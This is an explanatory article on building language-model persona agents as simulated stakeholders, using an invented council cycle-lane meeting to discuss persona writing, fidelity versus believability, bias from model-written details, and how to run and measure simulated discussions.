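# Language model agents as simulated stakeholders: building them and checking whether they are believable

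## What simulated stakeholders are and what has to be checked

A simulated stakeholder is a language model playing someone a decision would affect, such as a resident, a farmer or a local official. Researchers, planners and companies write descriptions of several such people, have the model discuss a proposal as each of them, and treat the answers or discussion as a preview of what a real community would say. Simulations are attractive because surveys and public meetings take time and money, whereas a planner can rerun a simulated meeting with a different proposal the next day. Checking whether the preview is accurate is harder, because a language model can produce fluent, sensible-sounding answers whatever the actual residents think.

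In an invented example, a town council plans to turn 40 parking places on a shopping street into a cycle lane. Before the public meeting, its staff simulate the meeting with six participants: a shop owner, a wheelchair user, a cycling parent, a delivery driver, an older resident and a transport officer. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) put a similar project to 200 human participants. They modelled it on a street redesign in Lausanne, with new bike lanes and fewer parking spaces. They chose people over a synthetic audience because synthetic audiences do not necessarily reproduce the range of preferences that real people have, a concern that also applies to the council's simulation.

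### From language model to simulated stakeholder

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how whole answers are generated from these probabilities. The software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The text that the user or developer supplies at the start is the prompt. If the prompt describes a character and sets up a conversation in which that character speaks next, a likely continuation is something such a character might say.

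A persona is the written description of a person (role, background, views) that the prompt tells the model to speak as. For the shop owner, it might begin, "You own a shoe shop on the high street and have traded there for 18 years." Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that a bare label such as "caregiver" leaves open how the agent should interpret a situation or settle a trade-off, so a persona must also specify values, goals, constraints and relationships.

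A persona agent is a language model given a persona and often a memory of earlier events. It can answer questions or take turns in a discussion, and one model with six different prompts can play all six participants in the council's meeting. A persona agent becomes a simulated stakeholder when somebody uses it to represent a person affected by a decision. The same software could play the shoe-shop owner in a game, but using it as a stakeholder adds the claim that the council can learn something about the shop owners on this street from what it says.

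Because the software draws each token at random, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting known as the temperature controls how much they differ. At temperature *T*, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) sets out, the probability *p* of each option changes in proportion to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*:

$$\tilde{p}_k \propto p_k^{1/T}$$

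Suppose the delivery driver must answer "no", "unsure" or "yes" to the cycle lane, and the model gives these answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) states that at 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the driver would answer "no" every time.

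Running the simulated driver a hundred times at a high temperature is unlikely to produce the range of opinion found among a hundred real drivers. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), models answered a six-item questionnaire with five possible answers to each item. Spread was measured as entropy, which is 0 bits when every answer is the same and 2.32 bits when all five are equally common. Real people averaged 2.20 bits, and a model with no background to work from averaged 1.24. Conditioning the persona on one other questionnaire raised the figure to 2.01, and no increase in temperature brought a comparable gain. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compares answers from GPT, Gemini and Grok at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and reports almost no change in their average or their spread. Some models no longer let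 users change the temperature. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a user moves it from its default.

### Where the practice came from

The goal of building believable characters is much older than language models. *Character-LLM* (2023) traces it to Thomas and Johnston's 1981 work on the "illusion of life" in animation and to Joseph Bates, who applied the idea to computer agents in 1994. Game developers then wanted believable characters too, and mostly scripted their behaviour with hand-written rules, which cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

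In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues replaced the rules with a language model and a memory, and filled a small simulated town with 25 characters who planned their days and invited one another to a party. They judged the characters by believability, in the animators' sense. They noted that verbs such as "plan" and "decide" are shorthand when applied to agents. They also said that designers should use such agents to complement human stakeholders, never to replace them.

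A second line of work began in survey research. In a 2023 study, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had a language model answer survey questions as people of particular backgrounds, and compared its answers with real survey results. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) credits them with the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the two match, and notes that companies now sell synthetic personas for testing products and services. Planners took an interest soon afterwards. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a 2024 system in which simulated residents repeatedly evaluated a plan and a planner agent revised it in response.

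Joon Sung Park, who had led the work on the simulated town, combined the two lines of research by building agents of 1,052 real people from two-hour interviews. He explained why in *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI): "If you're designing a new policy, you want your simulations to be accurate."

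### Four uses, and which of them need a matching population

Park's remark holds for some uses of a simulated meeting and not for others. The council might want only a list of arguments. If the wheelchair user's agent objects that a raised kerb along the lane would leave nowhere to lower a ramp, the objection is worth checking regardless of what produced it or how many residents would raise it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which reports simulated debates on Korean policy questions, treats finding arguments as a separate use with its own requirements. Over three rounds, the agents nearly doubled their stock of distinct reasons, and most gave reasons for both sides. For this purpose, the agents can misstate how many people hold each view, as long as they cover the population's concerns. The list fails if it omits an objection that later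 defeats the plan. Coverage is also hard to test. Jang and colleagues had benchmarks for real people's opinions but not for the arguments real people make.

Or the council's real transport officer might want to rehearse by taking her own seat and facing the other five. Park and colleagues propose this kind of use, as a safe way to practise conversations full of conflict. She needs opponents who react plausibly and press her hard, but they need not be typical. Unusually hostile shop owners may prepare her better than average ones.

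Training differs from rehearsal because the skill has to carry over to many later meetings. *Roleplay-doh* (2024), a paper on simulated patients for counsellors, mentions similar systems for practising teaching and conflict resolution. According to the paper, practice with any of these systems transfers only if the simulation is faithful to what learners will meet in real situations. The agents therefore have to behave as people do in those situations, but they don't have to reproduce how opinion divides across a town.

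*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a simulation of a graduation ceremony, built with a university's emergency team to study how crowds would move and communicate in an emergency. It eventually had 13,000 agents. The team used it to shape volunteer training and evacuation procedures, and nobody treated it as a forecast. Even so, the officials engaged with it seriously only where they could check its output against something real.

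Forecasting is the most demanding use of simulated stakeholders. A council that wants to know what share of residents will object, or whether older people will mind more than younger ones, needs agents that match both the real population's average and the differences between its groups. An average alone can mislead. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this with eight fairly small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). The study used a survey experiment in which 843 Americans rated affordable housing 2 miles from home and again an eighth of a mile away, and measured how much more owners' support fell than renters' as the housing came closer. The human difference was 0.285 points on a four-point scale. The difference for one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, was 0.242, close enough to pass the test the researchers had fixed in advance.

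A planner who saw only that average would have missed several problems. The model understated the contrast among Republicans and overstated it among Independents. Its answers within a typical group varied about a tenth as much as people's did. Reversing the order of the questions changed its result by 0.367, which is more than the effect itself.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, rank the uses in a similar order. They see high value in games and training, where plausibility matters most. They accept exploratory work if its patterns persist when the prompts are reworded and when the model is changed, and they consider precise forecasts from off-the-shelf models unsupported.

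Council staff will tend to mix these uses. Those who set out to collect arguments will notice that four of the six agents opposed the lane, and somebody will put that number in a briefing. They will then have made a poor forecast, because the count depends heavily on which stakeholders they chose to simulate. Replacing the delivery driver with a second cyclist may well change it.

### Believability, consistency and fidelity

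Anyone who vouches for a simulated stakeholder could be making one of three claims, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

Believability is how plausible an observer finds the agent's behaviour for a person of that description, so it depends on the observer as well as the agent. Researchers measure it by asking people to rank or score transcripts, or to tell an agent's text from a human's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes studies that treat raters' failure to tell the two apart as evidence that a simulation is valid. That inference is weak because a rater who has never met a delivery driver compares the agent with an idea of delivery drivers, and a stereotype may match that idea very well. Taillandier and colleagues use "Fluency Fallacy" for the general mistake of taking plausible language as a sign of valid underlying behaviour.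 Still, believability is sometimes all an evaluator can assess. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* points out that where no data on real people exist, the main fallback is a limited judgement of whether the output looks right.

Consistency is how far the agent avoids contradicting itself, its persona and known facts, within a conversation and across repeats. A shop owner with 18 years on the street should not recall opening last spring, and should not welcome the lane in one run and fight it in the next for no reason. Shanahan and colleagues explain why this can't be assumed, using a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object and reveal it at the end. If that last reply is regenerated, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because the model never settled on one. Similarly, the model makes up whatever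 details the persona leaves open during the conversation, and may make up different ones next time.

Consistency is also harder to maintain in longer simulations. *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, compares the first and last tenths of each simulation to see whether the agents have drifted from speaking like the people they simulate towards generic talk.

Fidelity is how closely the agents' answers match those of the real people they stand for, individually or as a group. *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 122 papers on role-playing agents and classes measures of this kind as "external alignment", separate from "internal consistency". The council's staff can test consistency with only the agents and their personas, but to test fidelity they need answers from actual residents, which the simulation was supposed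 to save them from collecting. They also need more than one agent for each group, because real older residents disagree with one another about parking and a single agent gives only one opinion.

Suppose the older resident's agent does well on the first two checks. Councillors who read the transcript feel they know the woman, and in ten separate runs the agent says each time that the council should ask drivers to be considerate before it brings in fines. But the council then surveys its residents over 60, and more than half want the fines.

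Jang and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in South Korea. They asked 640 personas, running on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, whether environmental problems call first for stronger penalties and enforcement or for voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. Among personas aged 60 and over, 32% chose penalties, the lowest share of any age group. In the national survey, 53% of people that age chose them, slightly more than the 49% among those aged 19 to 29. A reader of the same model's debates would have seen no sign of this mismatch. Two other models, acting as judges, rated the debates as respectful and the agents as more responsive to one another with each round. Matching the survey would not have shown that the agents could speak plausibly either, since a weighted coin could reproduce the older Koreans' split exactly.

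## Writing the personas

So far the council's six participants are little more than job titles. To turn them into personas, the staff have to list the people the lane affects, decide whom each participant represents, separate each participant's role from their background, find a source for the background and write it. Then they have to edit small parts of the text and see how much the answers change. Ye, Li and colleagues argue in *MetaPersona* (2026) that if the personas misrepresent the population, careful prompting during the simulation can't correct the problem.

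### Seats, roles and backgrounds

Staff should start the list of stakeholders by observing the street rather than by asking a model. A model's list will probably contain the people who usually appear in news stories about cycle lanes. Staff who watch the 40 parking places for a few days may also find carers on short visits, a Sunday congregation and shop assistants who park all day.

Next, the staff decide who each seat represents. "The shop owner" could be one real trader, a typical trader on this street, or one of several agents who together cover the range of traders. A typical trader is the easiest to write but the least informative, because combining a café owner who wants tables on the pavement with a shoe seller who wants parking produces a person who doesn't exist.

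A role is what the participant does in the process, including why they have a seat, whom they speak for, what they know and what they can decide. A background is who they are. The transport officer's role is to present the scheme and answer questions about it. Her background might include that she cycles to work or has a father who can't walk far. In their survey of role-playing agents, Chen and colleagues sort the contents of personas into six kinds: activity history, beliefs and values, demographics, psychological traits, skills and expertise, and social relationships. Skills and relationships mostly belong to the role, and demographics, history and traits to the background. Beliefs and values need the most care in either place, since a participant's belief about parking largely determines their answer about the lane.

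Writing the role and background separately lets the staff change one while keeping the other fixed. If the officer defends the lane whether she is described as a keen cyclist or a lifelong driver, her support comes from her role. Role instructions can also determine the outcome. Telling an agent to "speak up for local traders" is close to telling it to object, whatever biography follows.

An agent also needs the knowledge that goes with its role. Sun, Zhan and Such (2024), in *Building Better AI Agents*, give the example of an agent playing an eye doctor, which must handle complex questions about eye disease. The transport officer's persona should therefore include the real drawings, lane widths and traffic counts. Otherwise the model will make up plausible ones for the other agents to argue about.

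### Where the background can come from

| Source | What it costs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One-line role | A sentence | A distinct point of view |
| Demographic attributes | Census records, often free | A realistic mix of ages, incomes and households |
| Model-written life story | Computing time for each persona | A voice, a history and many details that nobody has checked |
| Survey answers | An existing survey of the population, or a new one | Real people's views on related questions |
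| Interview transcript | Hours with each person | One person's own reasons in their own words |

A one-line role is more effective than its length suggests. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 open-ended questions at five levels of persona detail: no persona, a one-sentence occupation, basic demographics, a profile of about 60 words, and a biography of about 150. Yao used a separate model to split the answers into single opinions, then measured variety by how much these differed in meaning. On most models, the one-sentence occupation produced most of the total gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced variety on three of the seven. The 60-word profile had almost no further effect, and the biography increased variety slightly.

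Adding personas widened the range of opinions more than adding detail did. When Yao split 20 personas at random into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. For a council collecting objections, ten shop owners described in one line each are probably more useful than one shop owner with a life story. But Yao's measure covers only the range of views, not how common each one is, and opinions that no resident would hold could raise the score. It may also miss some effects of detail. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, found that richer personas widened the spread of stances in simulated social media posts but left the wording about as uniform as before.

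Demographic attributes let a team match the make-up of a town, which one-line roles can't do. It is better to take these attributes from records of whole individuals than from separate totals, because drawing age from one table and occupation from another will eventually produce implausible combinations, such as a 19-year-old retired surgeon. The weakness of demographics is that the model may exaggerate how much they determine a person's views. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, gave GPT-4.1 personas consisting of little more than age, sex, race and state, and asked how each would vote in the 2024 American presidential election. The model predicted that every Black persona would vote for Kamala Harris, whereas about 83% of Black voters did.

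Survey answers record what people think as well as who they are. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which structured survey data worked about as well as richer material, while personas with only age, gender, race and political ideology did significantly worse. Li and Yao saw a similar gain on health questions. They first gave 33 facts about each of 100 Americans to GPT-4.1, then added 30 more about their vaccination habits and views on healthcare. Accuracy rose from 59% to 75% on whether modern treatments are worth their cost, a question that divides the public almost evenly, and from 89% to 94% on childhood vaccines. About 90% of respondents gave the same answer to the vaccine question, so the initial 89% was no better than always guessing the majority view.

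The data have to concern the people being simulated and the subject of the survey. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, built personas from several kinds of public behavioural data. Personas built from data on other subjects rarely did better than basic demographics, largely because the people in the data differed from the target population. Personas built from surveys on the same subject predicted answers to new questions better the more past answers they included. An old parking survey of this town may therefore be more useful to the council than a large file of general consumer data.

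Where no such survey exists, published research can at least suggest which attributes matter. Ye and colleagues built a database of 11,638 studies of human behaviour. For a given question, their software finds the relevant studies, picks the few traits that most often link demographics to the outcome, and assigns values to each persona according to its demographics. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer, is a relevant trait for telling real headlines from fake ones. The method had the lowest error on that task with all three models they tried. Results were mixed on attitudes to income redistribution, and with GPT-5.2 the method led on none of the measures. Building a population cost under $0.50 per task, 10 to 50 times less than having a model write or fill in every persona.

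Interviews, like the two-hour ones used to build Joon Sung Park's agents, are the most expensive source of material for personas. But a council can afford six, and the traders are a short walk away.

### A life story instead of a list

Teams that can't interview anyone often have a model write the life story. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They have the model invent a person first and determine that person's attributes afterwards, rather than giving it a list of attributes and asking for a biography to fit.

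1. A base model receives a simple request, "Tell me about yourself", and writes an answer in the first person. A base model has learned only to continue text and has not had the later training, called instruction tuning, that turns it into a helpful assistant. The request is simple because academic wording draws out more educated characters. Moon and colleagues collected about 10,000 of these backstories.
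2. A model answers demographic questions as the author of each story, 40 times per question. A story that never mentions age might come out as 70% likely to belong to someone over 65. Where the text states an age, income or education outright, another model simply looks it up.
3. Software matches the stories to real survey respondents.
4. Each matched story goes into the prompt, followed by the respondent's demographics and the survey questions, and the model answers as the story's author.

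The match in the third step depends on a weight for each pair of respondent *i* and story *j*. It is the product, over the *k* demographic questions, of the probability that the story's author has the respondent's trait:

$$w(h_i, v_j) = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_{jl} = t_{il})$$

For a respondent who is a woman over 65, a story whose author is 70% likely to be over 65 and 90% likely to be a woman scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A story with probabilities of 30% and 95% scores 0.285, so it is a worse match. In the simpler version of the matching, each respondent gets the highest-scoring story, and several respondents may get the same story.

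Moon and colleagues prefer a story to a list because a story can include information that nobody thought to put in a field. In one of their examples, a person in their 60s who grew up poor in the backwoods remembers their mother spending the last of the money on roses. The text states an age and a region, but it also conveys thrift, affection and a way of talking, which narrow down what such a person would plausibly say next. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason from psychology. Dan McAdams's theory of narrative identity holds that people make sense of themselves through the story they tell about their lives.

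The measured advantage of backstories is small. Moon and colleagues compared simulated answers with real ones by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to shift to match the other, so lower is better. On a survey about food and medicine, the base model Llama 3 70B scored 0.227 with backstories, 0.238 with a question-and-answer list of demographics and 0.254 with a short rule-based biography. Two random halves of the real respondents differed by only 0.057, so most of the gap between simulated and real answers remained. With another base model, Mixtral, the rule-based biography beat these backstories on two of the three surveys. The match was also worse for people over 65 (0.303) than for those under 50 (0.200), which matters to a council simulating an older resident.

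Kang and colleagues later made the stories longer by having the model answer a series of open interview questions, each with the earlier answers in view. The transcripts were produced without human participants and averaged 2,500 tokens. A second model rejected answers that contradicted the story so far, for example when a narrator who grew up in California later claimed always to have lived elsewhere. On questions about how American partisans see one another, using these transcripts brought the simulated answers up to 87% closer to real people's than earlier methods had.

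Both teams used base models to write the stories, but most people have access only to chat models, which are instruction-tuned. Moon and colleagues call such models completely unsuitable for the task, because they give short, evasive life stories and then answer in a uniformly helpful way. In their tests, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.413 with the same backstories. Ye and colleagues tried life stories written from demographics with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on three tasks. Compared with demographics alone, the stories lowered the average error in five of the nine combinations of model and task and raised it in the other four. They helped on every task with DeepSeek and on none with GPT-5.2.

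### When the model supplies the details

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how a simulated electorate changes as a model writes more of each voter's persona. They began with 1,000 people per American state, taking age, sex and race from census data. In the second version, a model added measurable facts such as income, education and occupation, mostly from fixed lists. In the third, it added personality scores, habits, religion, ideology and party. In the fourth, it wrote a free description from the census facts. Six open models produced about a million personas, and the models answered as one another's personas as well as their own.

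With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and voter, the bare census personas came closest to the actual 2024 presidential election result. Simulated opinion moved left with each grade, and by the fourth, every state voted Democratic, although the Republican candidate won the real election. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, even though the models' training data presumably included those results. The pattern held across the six models. Li and colleagues found one exception outside that group, the chat model Yi-34B, which leaned strongly right.

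Part of the shift occurs because the form for the third grade has a space for party, and once the writing model has filled in "Democrat", the answering model's choice is largely determined. But the shift also appears when party isn't mentioned. Li and Yao ran the first two grades of the same personas through GPT-4.1 in nine states. Personas with census facts alone gave the right winner in eight. Adding the writing model's measurable facts, still with no mention of party, reduced that to five and raised the Democratic share in all nine. Even the census-only personas predicted vote shares poorly. They gave Harris 98.2% of the vote in California, where she won 58.7%.

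The drift went beyond voting. As the model supplied more detail, the personas increasingly chose a greener car at $35,000 over a dirtier one at $25,000, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show which way the choices shifted but not how far they were from people's real choices. A council that lets a model invent its residents might well overestimate support for the cycle lane.

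The invented people were also unusually contented. Their descriptions were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and mostly left out hardship. Researchers' instructions may encourage this. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) prints its prompt for turning four demographic facts into a description of 120 to 150 words. The description should include hobbies, a most memorable experience and a life goal, "so that a reader feels meeting a genuine person". A model can meet this request for believability without describing anyone who is bored, resentful or behind with the rent.

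It isn't clear how much of the problem comes from the model that writes the personas and how much from the model that answers as them. Like Li and colleagues, Moon and colleagues had a chat model write life stories from demographics. When the Mixtral base model answered using those stories, its answers were closer to real people's than with any other kind of persona on two of the three surveys, so the answering model evidently matters a great deal. But in the study by Li and colleagues, the answers moved left even when the answering model stayed the same, so the written details also have an effect.

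### Accurate details, exaggerated people

Basing personas on survey data avoids having to invent them, but it can still give a single answer too much prominence. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) took their personas from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of real voters. One is a 32-year-old Californian data analyst who voted for Joe Biden, is "a strong Democrat", loves scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association. The loves and hates come from a rating scale, where a score above 90 out of 100 became "You love", so a rating the respondent gave once, among hundreds of questions, became the most vivid line in the persona.

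They placed 500 such agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, in a simulated version of Twitter. At each step an agent read ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five chosen to favour the opposing party. It could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, it saw the author's public biography and decided whether to follow them. The researchers measured the ties that formed with the E-I index, where *EL* counts links between parties and *IL* links within them:

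$$EI = \frac{EL - IL}{EL + IL}$$

The index is −1 when nobody follows across party lines and −0.5 when a quarter of the links cross. With full personas, there were almost no cross-party ties. Michailidis and Santos cite earlier research which found that 20% to 33% of partisan following on the real Twitter crosses party lines.

They then removed three layers of political identity in turn: the lists of loves and hates, the statement of party, and the past vote. They ran each version ten times for 5,000 steps. Removing the layers only from the public biographies made no significant difference. When the layers were also removed from the internal personas, cross-party ties rose significantly once the lists and the party statement were gone, and rose further without the past vote. The agents kept a liberal or conservative leaning and their list of important national problems in every version.

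Michailidis and Santos conclude that the model treats statements in a persona as instructions to follow. Real people hold strong opinions without acting on them at every opportunity, but the agent had read "You hate Donald Trump" just before each decision. The results are preliminary and come from one small model, and using fewer lines in the persona did not make the agents accurate in general. Still, the results show that a few true sentences can determine a simulation's outcome, and that shortening what other participants can see won't help if those sentences stay in the agent's own prompt.

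### The shop owner in three grades

The council's staff could write the shop owner as a bare role:

> You own a shoe shop on the high street.

They could add facts that somebody can check:

> You own a shoe shop on the high street and have traded there for 18 years. You are 57, rent the premises, employ two part-time assistants and drive in from a village four miles away.

Or they could go on to a life story, of the kind that a chat model or an imaginative colleague would produce:

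> You took over the shop from your father. Most of your customers come by car, and trade hasn't recovered since the council closed the car park behind the church. You are tired of officials who have never run a business.

Each line leaves the model something to fill in, and the likeliest filling is whatever usually accompanies such a line in written text.

| Line | What the model is likely to assume |
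|---|---|
| Owns a shoe shop | Customers need parking, and the owner fears losing it |
| 18 years on the street | Attachment to the street as it is |
| Aged 57 | Dislike of change, little interest in cycling |
| Rents, with two assistants | Thin margins, so any loss of trade is a threat |
| Drives in from a village | A personal interest in one of the 40 places |
| Most customers come by car | The lane will cut sales |
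| Trade never recovered after the car park closed | The council has done this before and was wrong |
| Tired of officials | Hostility to the scheme before anyone describes it |

The first five assumptions are guesses that the model could make differently from one run to the next, but the last three lines leave almost no room for variation. An agent with the full persona will oppose the lane, and the briefing will report that traders fear for their business, even though a council employee wrote that fear into the prompt. If the persona had instead said that most customers walk and that sales rose when the council widened the pavement, the agent would probably have supported the lane, and it would have been believable too.

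Some personas can include attitudes. If a real trader said in an interview that most of her customers drive, that line is evidence, and leaving it out would make the agent less like her. If the transport officer wants a hostile opponent to practise against, the staff can write one. But it is a mistake for them to invent an attitude and later count the agent's stance as a finding.

### Testing small changes and keeping a record

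To find out which lines determine the stance, the staff can change one at a time and keep everything else the same. They might make the owner 37, delete the car park, or replace the shoe shop with a bookshop. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an experiment like this with 1,000 personas, 15 questions and three conditions. The order of the attributes and the wording of the questions stayed the same. Each of the 45,000 answers came from a fresh call to the model, with no memory of the others. The experiment also distinguished between deleting an attribute and marking it "not recorded", because a model may read "not recorded" as a fact about the person.

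Its figures show why testing a change once isn't enough. When the researchers repeated a call with nothing altered, the two answers agreed exactly in only 70.5% of cases. So if the shop owner switches sides after one edit, the edit may not be the cause. The staff need to run both versions perhaps 20 or 30 times and compare how often each opposes the lane. They can also test an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a new first name. If the name changes the stance as much as the car park does, the staff can't learn much about traders from either result. If the stance turns out to depend entirely on the line about customers arriving by car, the staff can check that line by standing outside the shop and counting how many do.

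Others can repeat the work only if they have the exact text of each persona and know where it came from. *Whose Personae?* (2025) recommends stating the task, the target population and the datasets that a team used, modified or created. For the council, that means noting beside each line whether it came from a public record, a survey, an interview, a model or a colleague who made it up. If a model wrote the line, the note should include the model's name and version, the full prompt, the temperature and any later edits.

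The persona is only part of what the agent receives. Sarangi and colleagues list separate components that can each change the result: the model that plays the agent, its standing instructions, its memory and the procedure that turns these into an action. Their software saves each run's complete settings, its random seeds (the numbers that fix the software's random choices) and a log of what every agent did. A small team can keep the same records in a folder. It should also keep the personas it dropped, with the reasons, because leaving out the one trader who welcomed the lane changes the meeting as much as rewriting the others.

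## Running the discussion

Once the six personas are written, the council's staff have to turn them into a meeting. Somebody has to program much of what happens without planning in a real meeting, including which messages each agent receives, how much of the discussion it retains and when the meeting ends. Several of these choices change the result.

### Turns and hearing

The simplest rule for deciding who speaks next is a round-robin, in which the agents speak in a fixed order and get equal turns. *Point of Order* uses it for simulated civic meetings, although turns in its records of real meetings are far from equal. In the transcripts of the school board in Albemarle County, Virginia, the chair spoke 3,343 times, about half of all board members' turns, while another member spoke 60 times.

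A fixed order also means that the same agent opens every round. Jang and colleagues avoided this by drawing a new random order for each of their three rounds. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had all ten agents write at once, each having read only the previous round. This removes any advantage of speaking first or last, but agents must wait until the next round to answer a point.

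The order can also follow from people's roles. *A Role-Based Multi-Agent Model for Climate Adaptation Deliberation Across Living Labs* (Gürcan, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation that runs on fixed rules, with no language model. After the case is set up, experts share their assessments, then stakeholders take positions and influence one another, and finally decision-makers accept, reject or revise the proposal. Nobody has yet compared the design with a real deliberation, but the council could borrow the sequence by having the transport officer present her traffic counts before anyone takes a side.

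The staff then have to decide what each agent sees. In the debates by Jang and colleagues, every agent read the full transcript before speaking. In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models*, Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025) use one setting to control which agents can contact each other and another to control whose output each agent can see. The second setting matters wherever real people have unequal information. The delivery driver probably wouldn't know what the officer had told the shop owner in private.

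Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also had each agent name the others it took seriously, and from then on the agent heard only those. The researchers measured the spread of opinion as the standard deviation of stances on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents running on GPT-4.1 mostly chose others who agreed with them, and ended with a spread of 0.44, compared with 0.34 when everyone heard everyone. The spreads for GPT-5.6 Sol were 0.14 and 0.12, so the rule made almost no difference.

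### Memory and moderation

Six agents who each speak for 100 words in each of three rounds produce 1,800 words, which any current model can reread in full. Longer meetings need some way to discard part of the transcript. *Point of Order* keeps only the latest 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. In the council's meeting that would cover little more than one round, so by round three the shop owner could no longer see a promise the officer made in round one, or hold her to it.

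The alternative is to have a model summarise the earlier discussion. A summary keeps old points available to the agents, but the model's selection determines which points are treated as the main ones, and every agent then works from the same account. The staff should save the summaries along with the transcript so that they can check for omitted objections, which the agents would no longer see.

Someone may also have to keep the discussion on topic. An agent can act as chair, but its instructions can easily steer the outcome. For example, "Help the group find common ground" is close to an instruction to agree. A timetable is a more neutral way to keep the agents on topic. In one test, *Point of Order* put times beside the agenda items and told the agents to state the current time and item before speaking. With Meta's LLaMA 3.1 70B, the share of agenda items that the agents meaningfully discussed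 rose from 47% to 95%.

A person can also take part in the discussion by replacing any agent in the system by Zeng and colleagues. In their demonstration, the user played a researcher advising institutions on land use. The agents' policies often departed from the advice, and the user reported feeling frustrated. Including a person may be useful for rehearsal, but it makes the run hard to repeat.

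### Recording stances and stopping

The staff will want to know whether any agent has changed its position. If they ask in the open meeting, the answers become part of the discussion and may influence the next speaker. Jang and colleagues therefore questioned each agent privately before the debate and after every round, and kept the answers out of the conversation.

A single yes-or-no question hides small movements. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had agents rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with three statements favouring the policy and three opposing it. If all six count equally, the stance is

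$$x = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{k=1}^{6} s_k\,(q_k - 4)$$

where *q* is the rating and *s* is +1 for a favourable statement and −1 for an unfavourable one. Suppose the delivery driver rates the three statements in favour of the lane 3, 2 and 4, and the three against it 6, 5 and 5. The sum is −1 − 2 + 0 − 2 − 1 − 1 = −7, and the stance is −7/18, or about −0.39. An agent that agrees with everything scores 0, so mere agreeableness doesn't look like support.

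Unlike Jang and colleagues, this team showed each agent its own recent stances. That can affect the result, because Jang and colleagues found that restating an agent's starting position in one line made it much less likely to change sides later.

Another method infers an agent's stance from its comments. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a debate about rail and roads in an invented town, so that no model starts with a strong view of the place. A separate classifier estimates which side each comment supports, and the agent also gives its stance as a number from 0 to 100 in response to an independent request. Using both measures would help the council, since a polite comment can read as agreement when the agent's private rating still shows firm opposition.

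Most simulations stop after a fixed number of rounds. *Point of Order* stops when the scheduled meeting time runs out on a simulated clock, which advances one minute for each turn and another for every 100 words. *AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) simulates meetings about bus routes, in which a planning agent proposes a network, eight participants criticise it and vote between 0 and 1, and the planner revises it. The meeting ends when the average vote reaches 0.55 and the plan meets limits on unserved demand and on inequality between groups. If no plan passes within eight rounds, the software returns the best one.

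With the same limits, 90% to 100% of meetings about a small test network produced an acceptable plan, depending on who attended, compared with only 20% to 50% of meetings about a larger one. This kind of stopping rule therefore needs adjusting for each problem. The rule also affects what the result means, so if the council's staff let the agents talk until most agree, they can't report that agreement as a finding.

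Cho and Wu also varied who attended, from affluent older car owners to people who depend on buses, and found no statistically significant effect on the plans' overall results. They conclude that a well-designed procedure can reduce the influence of a skewed audience. Another possible explanation is that personas running on one model criticise bus routes in much the same way, whoever they represent. Cho and Wu offer the system as a way to test procedures and do not claim that it behaves like a real public meeting.

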